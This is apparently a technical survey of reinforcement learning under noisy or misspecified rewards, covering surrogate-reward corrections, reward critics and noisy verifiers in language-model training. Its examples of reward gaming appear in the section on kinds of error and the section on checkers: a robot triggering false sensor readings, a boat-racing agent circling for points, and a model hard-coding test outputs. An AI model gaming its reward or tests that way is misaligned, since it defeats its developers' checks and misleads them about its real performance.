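# Reinforcement learning with unreliable rewards and uncertain environment models: correction methods, Bayesian policies and their guarantees

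## How agents learn from reward, and what can be specified wrongly

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Engineers use these methods to train robots and game-playing programs, and they are now a standard stage in training language models for mathematics and programming.

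A reinforcement learning agent optimises what its designers specify, and they can get the reward or the environment wrong. The observed reward, which the agent receives in training, may differ from the true reward, which the designers intend and the agent may never see. The agent also often trains in a simulator, which may differ from the environment where it will work. Any such mismatch is a specification error. Two papers that first appeared as preprints in October 2018 each address one of these errors. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2020) corrects a noisy reward so that it is right on average. *Bayesian Policy Optimization for Model Uncertainty* (Lee, Hou and colleagues, 2018) trains an agent that assigns probabilities to the environments it might be in and uses those probabilities to choose its actions.

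### The decision problem

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The return from time t is the discounted sum of rewards from then on:

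G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in s and then following the policy. The Q-function of the best policy satisfies the Bellman equation, a recursive condition in which the value of an action is its immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the best action in the next state.

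Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a long technical survey, has a small example. A corridor has three cells and an exit at each end, and the agent can move up or down. Entering the bottom exit pays 1 and every other move pays 0. With γ = 0.9 the optimal Q-values are these:

| Cell | Move up | Move down |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 0.81 |
| Middle | 0.73 | 0.9 |
| Bottom | 0.81 | 1 |

Each extra step to the exit multiplies the value by 0.9, so the agent prefers the shorter route. With γ = 0, only the last move would have any value. With γ = 1, the two moves in the middle cell would have the same value, since the agent could turn round later.

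### What the learning rules do with the reward

Q-learning fills in such a table from experience. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in s′, the agent changes one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here η is the step size, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The reward enters the target directly, and later updates carry it back to earlier states. In the corridor, starting from a table of zeros with η = 1, the first episode to reach the bottom exit sets the bottom cell's "down" entry to 1. A later pass sets the middle cell's "down" entry to 0.9, and another sets the top cell's to 0.81.

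A wrong reward spreads in the same way. Suppose a faulty sensor at the top exit reports a reward of 1. Moving up from the top cell then appears to be worth 1, compared with 0.81 for moving down, so an agent that starts there leaves by the top exit and collects a true reward of 0. The learning algorithm is still working correctly. Q-learning with a table provably converges to the optimal Q-function for the observed reward if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the step sizes shrink suitably.

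Policy-gradient methods skip the table and adjust the parameters θ of the policy directly. The basic version, REINFORCE, runs an episode and then makes this update:

θ ← θ + η Σ_t γ^t G_t ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t)

Moving the parameters along the gradient term makes action a_t more likely. The return G_t scales the step, and a negative return reverses its direction. The estimate is very noisy in practice, so programmers subtract a baseline from the return, usually an estimate of V(s). This leaves the expected update unchanged, because the action probabilities sum to 1 and a constant added to every action's return therefore cancels out. With this baseline, the difference estimates the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state.

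REINFORCE and Q-learning respond differently to noisy rewards. The REINFORCE update is linear in the reward, so errors that average to zero also cancel in the average update, though they slow learning. Q-learning takes the maximum of several noisy estimates, which tends to be too high. Murphy illustrates this with a choice between a certain 0 and a state offering many actions whose rewards average −0.1 but vary widely. Some of those actions look good by luck, so the learner may prefer them to the certain 0. The effect fades with enough data, but this can take a while.

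### Language models and checkers

For a mathematics problem with a known answer, or a programming task with tests, a program can check whether a model's output is correct. This program, usually called a verifier, scores each output 1 or 0, and training on these scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The decision problem has a very simple structure, because the prompt is the only state, the whole answer counts as one action, and the episode then ends.

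The algorithm most closely associated with this kind of training is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its attraction is that it needs no second network to estimate the baseline. For each question the model writes a group of answers, often about eight, though *DeepSeekMath* used 64. The checker scores each one, and the algorithm computes

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.

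Every token of an answer receives that answer's advantage, and a policy-gradient step follows. The step is limited by a cap on how much any one update gains by changing a token's probability, and by a penalty for drifting from a reference model. Murphy explains that without the penalty, the model can overfit to the reward function. *DeepSeekMath* took its scores from a trained reward model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, released in January 2025, applied GRPO to mathematics and coding problems with known answers. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes GRPO with a checker that scores an answer 1 if it is equivalent to the reference and 0 otherwise.

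A checker's mistake on one answer changes the advantage of every answer in the group. If a fraction q of the group scores 1, the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)), so each answer that scored 1 has advantage √((1 − q)/q) and each that scored 0 has −√(q/(1 − q)). If two of eight answers are right and the checker scores all eight correctly, the right ones get +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If the checker also accepts one wrong answer, that answer rises to +1.29, the two right answers drop to +1.29, and the five remaining wrong ones fall to −0.77.

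The effect is largest on questions the model cannot answer correctly. If all eight answers are wrong and the checker rejects them all, every score equals the mean and the question contributes nothing to the update. (*OR Else* (2026) notes that a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) If the checker wrongly accepts one of the eight, that answer gets +2.65, more than a right answer gets in the example above. This happens because the scores are divided by the standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that this division gives larger advantages on questions where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division, so the same false acceptance would get 0.875, which still pushes the model towards a wrong answer but is not amplified.

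### Four ways to be wrong

Designers who want a robot to keep a house's floors clean might give it a reward of 1 whenever a sensor reports that the patch the robot has just finished is clean.

Electrical interference might occasionally flip the reading, regardless of where the robot is or what it has been doing. This is random error, meaning that the chance of a wrong reading depends only on the true reward. Wang and colleagues mention temperature and lighting as physical causes of noisy rewards. Lighting is a borderline case because glare from a window affects one part of the floor, and the robot can choose whether to go there.

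Random error in the reward is mostly harmless if it averages to zero. But a reward that is always 0 or 1 can err in only one direction from each level, and the resulting bias can change which policy looks best. In the corridor example, suppose a true 0 is observed as a 1 with probability 0.1 (the false-positive rate, p_FP), and a true 1 is observed as a 0 with probability 0.2 (the false-negative rate, p_FN). Entering the bottom exit then gives an average observed reward of 0.8, once. Pacing inside the corridor gives an average of 0.1 per step indefinitely, which adds up to 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1 with γ = 0.9. An agent that maximises the observed return therefore never leaves the corridor, and its true return is 0.

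The sensor might instead fail in particular situations. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, imagine a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. Errors like this are systematic, meaning that they depend on the state or on features of the output. This one is also exploitable, because the robot can learn to trigger the false positive. Other systematic errors are not exploitable. If a sensor always reported one dark corner as dirty, the robot would neglect that corner, but it would have no false reward to seek. The difference matters because training makes rewarded behavior more frequent. A robot that steps into the shower once a week while exploring at random may stay there permanently after training.

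A third possibility is that the reward is correct everywhere but the environment differs from the model. For example, the robot might train in a simulator with dry wooden floors, then work in a house with wet tiles. It has the right goal but wrongly predicts what its actions will do. Lee and colleagues describe such cases using latent parameters, unknown quantities that determine which environment the agent is in. Their examples include road conditions for a self-driving car and the identity of the object in front of a robot arm. They also let the reward function depend on these parameters, so errors in the reward and errors in the environment model are harder to separate than the house example suggests.

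Finally, the instrument may work perfectly but measure the wrong quantity. If the floor sensor is replaced with an accurate scale under the dustbin, and the robot is rewarded for each gram of dirt it collects, it can earn more by emptying the bin onto the carpet and collecting the dirt again. Everitt and colleagues cite a real case in which an agent trained on a boat-racing game circled a small lagoon hitting the same targets, scored highly, and lost every race. Their formalism treats the lagoon and the shower alike, as states in which the observed reward exceeds the true one. The two kinds of error are different problems for an engineer, because comparing the shower sensor with an independent one would reveal the fault, whereas the scale would pass any test of its accuracy. Taking the same reading many times helps against random interference, but not against either of these errors.

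Checkers can fail in most of the same ways. A checker that compares text literally will reject "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2", a systematic false negative. A test suite that tries only three inputs will accept a program that just hard-codes the three expected outputs, and a model can learn to write such programs.

### Regret, and what a guarantee is

Researchers usually compare methods by their regret, a measure of the harm done. Everitt and colleagues define regret as the expected total true reward of the best policy for the actual environment, minus that of the agent's policy over the same period. In the corridor with the faulty top exit, an agent starting in the top cell could have collected 1 but collects 0, so its regret is 1. Worst-case regret is the largest regret across a set of environments that the agent might face. Because regret depends on true reward, an agent that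 sees only the observed reward cannot in general calculate its own regret.

A guarantee has three parts: an assumption about how the specification may be wrong, a measure of performance, and a bound on that measure. Wang and colleagues prove one for a version of Q-learning that uses their corrected rewards. They assume that rewards are bounded and that errors follow a confusion matrix C, a table of the probability of observing each reward level given the true one, which the learner knows and can invert. They also assume that the learner can sample any action in any state at will. Their measure is the gap in value between the learned policy and the optimal one. The bound is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most ε in every state once the learner has drawn a number of samples of order

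|S| |A| T / (ε² (1 − γ)² det(C)²) × log(|S| |A| T / δ),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and T is the number of learning phases. Halving the tolerated gap therefore costs about four times the samples, and as the observed reward becomes less informative the determinant det(C) shrinks towards zero and the cost grows without limit.

All of this assumes that a single confusion matrix describes the reward errors in every state. If the robot's errors come from the shower and not from random interference, that assumption fails and the theorem does not apply. The learner may still converge, but to a policy that is good for the wrong reward.

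The choice of measure also matters. Lee and colleagues maximise expected return averaged over the environments the agent considers possible, but a policy can do well on that average and still fail badly in one of them. They also don't offer a bound comparable to the one above. Like most policy-gradient methods, their algorithm finds only a locally optimal policy, one that no small change would improve, so the evidence for it is mainly experimental.

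## Random reward noise and how to reverse it

In the corridor, a sensor with a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.2 kept the agent pacing back and forth forever. A designer who knows those two rates can correct the training without fixing the sensor, by replacing each observed reward with a number chosen so that the errors cancel on average. Natarajan and colleagues used this idea in 2013 to train classifiers on mislabelled examples, and Wang and colleagues later applied it to reinforcement learning.

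### Solving for the surrogate reward

The confusion matrix C has a row j for each true reward level and a column k for each observed one, and the entries c_jk in each row sum to 1. With rewards of 0 and 1 and the corridor's error rates, the matrix is:

| True reward | Observed 0 | Observed 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The designer now needs two numbers: x₀, which the agent will receive whenever the sensor reports 0, and x₁, for whenever it reports 1. Each row of the matrix supplies one condition, that the average payment must equal the true reward:

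0.9 x₀ + 0.1 x₁ = 0

0.2 x₀ + 0.8 x₁ = 1

The solution gives the surrogate rewards x₀ = −1/7 (about −0.143) and x₁ = 9/7 (about 1.286). On a step whose true reward is 1, the agent receives on average 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1.029 − 0.029 = 1. On a step whose true reward is 0, it receives on average 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0.129 − 0.129 = 0. In the corridor, pacing now earns nothing on average and leaving by the bottom exit earns 1, so leaving is the best policy again.

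For any pair of error rates, with J = 1 − p_FP − p_FN, the same two equations give

x₀ = −p_FP / J and x₁ = (1 − p_FP) / J.

With M reward levels there are M equations. If R is the list of true levels and R̂ the list of surrogates, the equations are C R̂ = R, and the solution is R̂ = C⁻¹R. The surrogate is unbiased because row j of C R̂, the sum over k of c_jk R̂_k, is the average surrogate when the true reward is R_j, and the equation sets this average equal to R_j.

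All this requires C to be invertible. With two levels, C has no inverse when p_FP + p_FN = 1, because the sensor then outputs a 1 equally often whatever the true reward, so its readings carry no information about that reward. For continuous rewards, Wang and colleagues divide the range into M intervals and treat each as a level. Finer intervals reduce the rounding error but require learning a larger matrix.

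### What the correction costs

The first of the paper's three theorems is that Q-learning with surrogate rewards converges, with probability 1, to the optimal Q-function for the true reward. The proof tracks the gap between the current Q-table and the optimal one. The surrogate reward equals the true reward on average, so the two cancel in the average update to that gap, leaving at most γ times the largest gap in the table. The gap therefore shrinks on average, and because the surrogates are bounded, the random part of the updates vanishes as the step sizes fall. Ordinary Q-learning already handles rewards that are random but correct on average, and the surrogate makes a biased reward correct on average.

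The second theorem is the previous section's bound on the number of samples, which grows as 1/det(C)². With two reward levels, det(C) is J, so the factor in the example is 1/0.7² = 2.04, or about twice as many samples as with clean rewards. The factor is 25 when both error rates are 0.4 and 100 when both are 0.45.

These factors are upper bounds, because the learner has to estimate both the transitions and the average rewards, and in the proof the harder of the two determines the number of samples. With two reward levels and γ = 0.9, the transitions are harder to estimate unless |J| is below 0.2, so the noise may not increase the bound at the example's error rates.

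The third theorem shows that the variance of the surrogate reward is at least that of the true reward and at most M²R_max²/det(C)², where R_max is the largest true reward. In the example the upper limit is 4/0.49 = 8.2, which is very loose. The two surrogate values are only 1/J = 1.43 apart, so their variance can be at most 0.51. Still, the variance grows without bound as J approaches zero. For such cases, Wang and colleagues suggest giving the agent a weighted average of the observed and surrogate rewards, which introduces some bias but makes learning steadier.

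### When noise changes the best policy

An agent does not always need the correction. With rewards of 0 and 1, the average observed reward on a step is

p_FP + J × (true reward).

Over a whole run, then, a policy's observed return is J times its true return, plus p_FP for every step, suitably discounted. If the task never ends, every policy collects the same extra amount, p_FP/(1 − γ). A constant that all policies share cannot change their order, and neither can multiplying by a positive J. The noise slows learning down but leaves the best policy where it was. (If J is negative, the order reverses, and the agent learns the worst policy.)

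The argument fails when the agent can influence how long an episode lasts. Because the constant is added at every step, it rewards the agent for prolonging the episode if it is positive, as in the corridor, and penalizes the agent for doing so if it is negative.

CartPole, a standard test in which a cart has to keep a pole upright, has the opposite problem. The true reward is +1 for every step until the pole falls or 200 steps have passed. Since the task has only one reward level, Wang and colleagues added a false one, turning +1 into −1 with probability ω. The average observed reward per step is then 1 − 2ω. At ω = 0.3 the average is 0.4, and balancing the pole is still the best policy. At ω = 0.7 it is −0.4. Ignoring discounting, balancing for the full 200 steps then gives an expected observed return of −80, while dropping the pole after ten steps gives −4. The noisy reward therefore favors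 dropping the pole early, even though J = 1 − ω = 0.3 is positive.

With more than two reward levels, noise can change the ranking of policies in any task, including one that never ends. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 10 and another always gives 9, and the sensor reads the 10 as a 0 one time in five but makes no other errors. The better action now averages 8 and looks worse. The surrogate method corrects this if the designer knows the matrix. It replaces a reported 10 with 12.5 and leaves the other levels unchanged, so the better action averages 0.8 × 12.5 = 10.

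### Estimating the matrix by majority vote

Designers rarely know the matrix C, so Wang and colleagues estimate it during training, using a method borrowed from research on combining the answers of unreliable human labellers. The agent stores the rewards it has observed for each pair of state and action. The algorithm treats the most frequent reward for each pair as the true one and counts every other reading as an error. If a pair has produced eight 1s and two 0s, the algorithm treats its true reward as 1 and records two false negatives. Adding up the counts over all pairs gives the estimated matrix.

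The agent has to visit each pair many times for this to work, which is impossible if no state recurs exactly. The experiments therefore grouped CartPole's states into 80 cells and those of Pendulum, another control task, into 16,000. The estimate can also track changing noise, because old readings drop out of memory. In a small test task, the learner adapted to three shifts in the error rates over 70,000 steps.

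The vote assumes that each pair has one fixed true reward. For example, an agent with a perfect sensor might face two slot machines, one paying 1 with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.3. The vote assigns a true reward of 1 to the first machine and 0 to the second, and counts all other variation as noise, with p_FN = 0.4 and p_FP = 0.3. The surrogates then average 1 for the first machine and 0 for the second. If offered one pull of the first or three pulls of the second, the agent would choose the single pull, even though its expected payout is 0.6 and the expected payout of the three pulls is 0.9.

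It also assumes that the sensor is right more often than it is wrong. If the sensor instead flips 70% of readings in both directions, the vote picks the wrong level for nearly every pair, the estimated flip rate is 0.3, and the surrogate averages 1 where the true reward is 0 and 0 where it is 1. The agent can't detect this error from the readings alone, because a task with reward r and a flip rate of 0.7 produces the same distribution of readings as a task with reward 1 − r and a flip rate of 0.3. It needs other information to tell the two tasks apart.

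When the matrix is known, however, heavy noise need not be a problem. For example, a sensor that is wrong nine times in ten for both reward values is as informative as one that is right nine times in ten.

Wang and colleagues also allow a separate matrix for each state, in which case the worst state determines the bound on samples. This extension fails for the house robot's shower, where the sensor reports the maximum reward whatever the true reward is. The rows of that state's matrix are therefore identical, so its determinant is zero and no surrogate reward exists. The method works only for corruption that an invertible matrix describes, so it is consistent with the theorem of Everitt and colleagues that no agent can overcome arbitrary reward corruption.

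### CartPole and the puzzle at high noise

A simpler remedy is to average out the noise. Romoff and colleagues propose a version of this in *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), where a network learns to predict the observed reward from the state and action, and the agent trains on the predictions. Averaging removes the variance but leaves the bias, since the predictions converge to the mean of the observed rewards. CartPole shows the difference between the two remedies clearly, because the bias changes the best policy only when ω exceeds 0.5.

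Wang and colleagues compared their method with a plain running average on five learning algorithms: Q-learning, its close relative SARSA, two neural-network versions of Q-learning (DQN and Dueling DQN), and the cross-entropy method (CEM), which repeatedly samples policies and keeps the best. The scores are means over the last thirty episodes, with three random seeds, and the maximum score is 200. The agents were not given the noise rate.

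| Noise ω | Reward used | Q-learning | CEM | SARSA | DQN | Dueling DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Observed | 134.9 | 28.8 | 144.4 | 173.4 | 168.6 |
| 0.3 | Running average | 140.4 | 43.9 | 149.8 | 182.7 | 177.6 |
| 0.3 | Surrogate | 161.1 | 81.8 | 159.6 | 186.7 | 200.0 |
| 0.7 | Running average | 71.1 | 16.1 | 13.2 | 15.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.7 | Surrogate | 172.1 | 83.0 | 174.4 | 189.3 | 191.3 |

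At a noise rate of 0.3, the gaps are mostly modest, as expected when noise only slows learning. At 0.7, four of the five agents trained on averaged rewards drop the pole after about fifteen steps, because the reward averages −0.4 per step and ending the episode early limits the loss. Combining the surrogate with averaging added a few points in most cases.

The surrogate scores at 0.7 are harder to explain. They come from an estimated matrix, and at that noise level the vote should choose −1 for almost every state and action, which would make falling early look even better. The definition of ω does not explain them. The paper's appendix defines the noise by C = (1 − ω)I + ωN, where I is the identity matrix and N, for symmetric noise, is the identity with its columns in reverse order. With two reward levels, ω is therefore the flip rate, so 70% of the rewards are wrong at 0.7. The appendix's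 example likewise pairs a weight of 0.2 with flips of 0.2.

Yet Wang and colleagues report that the estimated error rates converged quickly for noise levels from 0.1 to 0.9, and they do not explain how a majority vote could achieve this. The implementation may have used extra information. In CartPole, a little would be enough. If a true −1 were known never to appear as +1, a single observed +1 would show that the true reward there was +1. The published voting rule does not use such information. The high-noise results are therefore good evidence that the surrogate reward works when the matrix is right, but not that voting can find the matrix.

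When noise was low, some agents learned faster from surrogate rewards than from the true ones. The paper conjectures that adding noise and then removing its bias makes the agent explore more.

### Pendulum and Atari

Pendulum rewards an agent for holding a pendulum upright, on a continuous scale from about −16.3 to 0. The experimenters divided this scale into 17 levels and trained two algorithms for continuous actions, DDPG and NAF, with different kinds of noise. The noise could change each level into only one other level for DDPG, but into any other level for NAF. At ω = 0.3, replacing the observed rewards with estimated surrogates raised DDPG's score from −1.23 to −1.05. It helped NAF far more, raising its score from −4.52 to −1.36. With a known matrix, DDPG scored −1.03 and NAF −1.15. The paper reports no Pendulum score with an estimated matrix at ω = 0.7.

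The main results come from training PPO, a popular policy-gradient algorithm, on Atari video games. In the published abstract, Wang and colleagues report average improvements over five games of 84.6% at a 10% error rate and 80.8% at 30%, using estimated matrices. The scores printed in the paper give 82.2% for the first figure. With the true matrix, the gains were 70.4% and 119.8%. Chance is the most likely explanation for the estimated matrices doing better than the true one at 10%, since each game had only three seeds.

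The preprint used the true matrix throughout and reported gains of 67.5% and 46.7%. Its scores for each game show how uneven the benefit was:

| Game | 10% noise: observed | 10% noise: surrogate | 30% noise: observed | 30% noise: surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 1,815 | 1,741 | 543 | 1,638 |
| Carnival | 1,239 | 3,630 | 920 | 966 |
| Phoenix | 4,609 | 7,586 | 2,600 | 4,172 |
| MsPacman | 1,709 | 2,547 | 1,110 | 1,470 |
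| Seaquest | 849 | 1,611 | 728 | 409 |

The correction did not help in Alien at 10% noise, and it cut the Seaquest score by 44% at 30% noise. The average gain comes from comparing mean scores across games with very different point scales, so Phoenix alone accounts for more than half of the improvement at 30% noise.

The constant offset could account for much of this large gain at only 10% noise. These five games give a reward of 0 or 1 on each step, usually 0. If the true reward is 1 on one step in fifty, scoring adds 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016 per step to the average observed reward, while false positives add 0.1 per step for any agent that merely stays alive.

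Sparse rewards also make the voting unreliable. Game screens hardly ever repeat, so for the published version the experimenters treated each group of 32 adjacent screens as one state. The vote in nearly every group will be 0, which leaves little data on how often the agent receives a 0 when the true reward is 1.

### Learning what the true reward probably was

The surrogate method uses only the reported reward. If the reported reward in a state was 10 on a hundred visits and is now 0, the method still substitutes the surrogate for 0. *The Distributional Reward Critic Architecture for Perturbed-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhu and Perrault, 2024) presents a method that also uses the state and action and needs no confusion matrix. This method assumes that the errors depend only on the true reward and that, for every state and action, the agent observes the true level most often.

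The reward range is cut into equal intervals, and noise moves a reward by a whole number of them. A neural network, the critic, takes a state and action and predicts the probability of each interval. Its training data are the noisy observations. The algorithm then picks the most probable interval and shifts the observed reward into it:

corrected reward = observed reward + interval width × (predicted interval − observed interval).

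In the earlier example, the critic would learn that the better action usually gives a reward of 10, and would replace a stray 0 with 10. The corrected reward is then the same on every visit, which removes the surrogate's extra variance. Chen and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible network recovers the true reward exactly, given unlimited samples of every state and action and the right intervals.

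This is still a majority vote, but it now pools evidence from similar states, so the method does not have to divide the states into cells. The basic critic needs the reward range and the number of intervals. A general version estimates both. It takes the range from recent rewards, ignoring the highest and lowest 1%, and trains several critics with different numbers of intervals. The critics' prediction error rises as intervals are added and levels off around the true number, and the algorithm uses this pattern to choose a critic.

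Chen and colleagues ran four simulated robot tasks with 6, 10 or 16 reward intervals and four noise levels, 48 settings in all, with 50 seeds each. The basic critic had the best score, or came within 5% of it, in 44 of the 48. The best competitor, reward estimation, managed 11. The surrogate method received the true matrix, since the tasks were too complex for voting. These are the scores with 10 intervals and half of the rewards wrong:

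| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no correction | 2,188 | 948 | 1,464 | −42.4 |
| Reward estimation | 2,104 | 1,166 | 1,727 | −77.8 |
| Surrogate, true matrix | 2,632 | 763 | 884 | −19.0 |
| Basic critic | 2,687 | 2,279 | 2,238 | −5.4 |
| General critic | 2,664 | 2,259 | 2,170 | −20.5 |

In HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the surrogate method did worse than no correction, even though it had the true matrix. Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that the method cannot use the state to filter out noise. The second weakens the comparison, since the method's results depend strongly on a scaling factor that they left at 1 for these tasks because tuning it would require the true rewards.

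Pendulum avoids that objection, because there they used the settings of Wang and colleagues. Scores closer to zero are better:

| Noise ω | No correction | Surrogate, estimated matrix | Surrogate, true matrix | Basic critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −157.0 | −154.0 | −147.3 | −146.5 |
| 0.5 | −166.4 | −167.8 | −188.4 | −153.8 |
| 0.7 | −322.8 | −347.8 | −291.2 | −149.3 |
| 0.9 | −786.0 | −942.9 | −1,192.2 | −438.2 |

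The bottom row illustrates how removing bias can add variance. Errors here moved rewards to other levels at random. If they spread evenly over the 16 wrong levels, the average observed reward at ω = 0.9 rises by only 0.044 for each unit of true reward. The inverse matrix therefore has to scale up the rewards about 23-fold, which also amplifies the noise. Because every Pendulum episode has the same length, noise spread this evenly would not change the best policy, and an agent that left the rewards uncorrected would at least avoid the extra variance.

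Even spreading also explains why the critic works despite such high noise. At ω = 0.7 with 17 levels, the true level still accounts for 30% of observations and each wrong one for about 4%. With fewer levels, this gap is smaller. In HalfCheetah at ω = 0.7, the basic critic scored −3 with 6 intervals and 2,250 with 16. Rare rewards are also a problem because a critic can fit the common ones and treat the rest as errors. To counter this, Chen and colleagues gave extra weight in training to predictions that were many intervals off. Without this weighting, the average HalfCheetah score fell from 2,127 to 852.

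With two reward levels, the true reward is observed more often than the false one only while the flip rate is below one half. Above that, the critic would learn that each step of balancing in CartPole is worth −1, and it would change the remaining accurate rewards to match. The CartPole tests of Chen and colleagues stop at a flip rate of 0.4, where the critic scored 332, while uncorrected DQN and the surrogate method with an estimated matrix both scored 252. At 0.1, the critic scored 455, uncorrected DQN 394, and the surrogate method 340 with an estimated matrix and 264 with the true one. The score of 264 is strange because the correction changes the rewards only slightly at that noise level, and in the original experiments the surrogate method had lifted DQN to a perfect score.

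## Noisy checkers in the training of language models

A checker that scores answers 1 or 0 is a reward sensor with two levels, so the confusion matrix from the previous section applies to it. Each episode is a single answer, so a model cannot collect more false positives by making the episode last longer, as it could in the corridor. Noise can still slow training or, if it is bad enough, make the model worse.

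A checker's J = 1 − p_FP − p_FN is the share of right answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. J is 0 for a coin toss and negative for a checker that accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones.

### The sign of J decides the direction

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive what GRPO does to a model's answers to one question when the checker makes random errors. Let w be the probability that the model answers wrongly. Right answers score 1 − p_FN on average and wrong ones p_FP, so right answers lead by J. GRPO's division by the standard deviation, σ = √(q(1 − q)), turns this into an average lead of J/σ in advantage. Here q is again the share of answers that the checker accepts, which in a large group is close to its average:

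q = (1 − p_FN)(1 − w) + p_FP w

To see how the lead changes w, suppose that a single parameter z, the log-odds of a wrong answer, controls the model. A policy-gradient step multiplies each answer's advantage by the gradient of its log-probability, which is 1 − w for a wrong answer and −w for a right one. On average, the step then moves z in proportion to −w(1 − w) J/σ. A small change in z moves w by w(1 − w) times as much, so

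dw/dt = −η (J/σ) w² (1 − w)²,

where η is the step size.

Everything on the right except J and the minus sign is positive, so the share of wrong answers, w, shrinks towards zero when J is positive and grows towards one when J is negative. When J is zero, w has no average trend and changes only through random sampling. For any checker with a positive J, the noise affects only how quickly w approaches zero.

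The speed of improvement also depends on how often the model already answers a question correctly. With a perfect checker, the model improves about 127 times as fast on a question that it gets right half the time as on one that it gets right once in a hundred tries. It does not improve at all on a question that it never gets right.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with 10,239 Python programming tasks. They flipped the unit tests' verdicts at random, separately for each answer. They trained the model for two passes through the data, with groups of eight answers and no penalty for drifting from the starting model. They measured the share of 594 held-out problems the model solved at the first attempt, averaged over five runs. Before training, it scored 12.8%.

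| p_FP | p_FN | J | Final accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The signs match the prediction. The claim about where training ends up is harder to judge because even the clean run stopped at 20.8%, far from any limit. The collapse at J = −0.1 was also much faster than the equation predicts, since the equation gives an initial speed less than a tenth of the clean run's. Rad and colleagues suspect that the training software contributed. It scores answers that exceed the length limit as 0, which adds false negatives and lowers J further.

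### Why false positives cost more here

The two runs at J = 0.3 differ by 1.4 points. The paper connects this difference to its result that, late in training, the share of wrong answers falls as 1/t² if the checker has no false negatives and only as 1/t if it has some. But that result implies that the checker with only false positives should have done better, and it did worse.

A better explanation is the model's low accuracy at the start of training. Nearly nine in ten of its answers were wrong, so a false-positive rate of 0.7 gave many wrong answers a score of 1. This increases the standard deviation of the scores, σ, by which GRPO divides. At 12.8% accuracy, σ is 0.44 with the false positives and 0.19 with the false negatives, so J/σ is 0.68 and 1.56 respectively.

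That overstates the gap for groups of eight. The checker with only false negatives rejects all eight answers 73% of the time, and those groups produce no update. If every question were equally hard, the average first update, counting those groups, would be 33% of the clean update with only false negatives, 27% with only false positives, and 61% for the checker with J = 0.7. The measured gains follow the same order.

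The formula is symmetric, though, so false negatives do more harm on questions that the model mostly gets right. The finding that false positives are worse therefore applies only to hard questions, at least when errors are random.

### Two corrections, and why GRPO cancels them

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, bring the surrogate reward to language models under the name "backward correction". With r for the observed score, the corrected score is

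(r − p_FP) / J.

This correction has no effect if the programmer passes the corrected scores to standard GRPO. In the first section's group of eight with two accepted answers, the advantages were +1.73 and −0.58. With p_FP = 0.1 and p_FN = 0.2, the corrected scores are 1.286 and −0.143, with a group mean of 0.214 and a standard deviation of 0.619, and the advantages are the same as before. Subtracting the mean removes any added constant, and dividing by the standard deviation removes any positive factor. With only two possible scores, every correction is equivalent to multiplying by a factor and adding a constant, so GRPO cancels it as long as accepted answers still score higher.

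Cai and colleagues therefore skip GRPO's normalization. For the backward correction, they compute an answer's advantage by subtracting the average corrected score of the other answers in the group from its own corrected score. If they scale the result, they divide it by a fixed or slowly changing number.

Cai and colleagues' "forward correction" needs only the false-negative rate, p_FN. It gives an accepted answer the weight p_FN and a rejected one the weight p_FN − 1. With p_FN = 0.2, these are 0.2 and −0.8. The average weight of a right answer is then 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. If p_FP = 0.1, the average weight of a wrong answer is 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, which is −J. Training therefore works only by making wrong answers less likely. Cai and colleagues prove that the average update is J times the update that perfect rewards would give.

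There is a shorter way to see this. Both weights equal the observed score minus the same constant:

weight = r − (1 − p_FN)

Subtracting a constant from every answer's reward leaves the average policy-gradient update unchanged, as the first section showed for baselines. So the forward correction has the same average update as the raw noisy scores. That update already points in the right direction whenever J is positive, and a wrong estimate of p_FN would not change its direction. Cai and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the constant doesn't change the average update, but argue that it still matters in finite batches with clipping.

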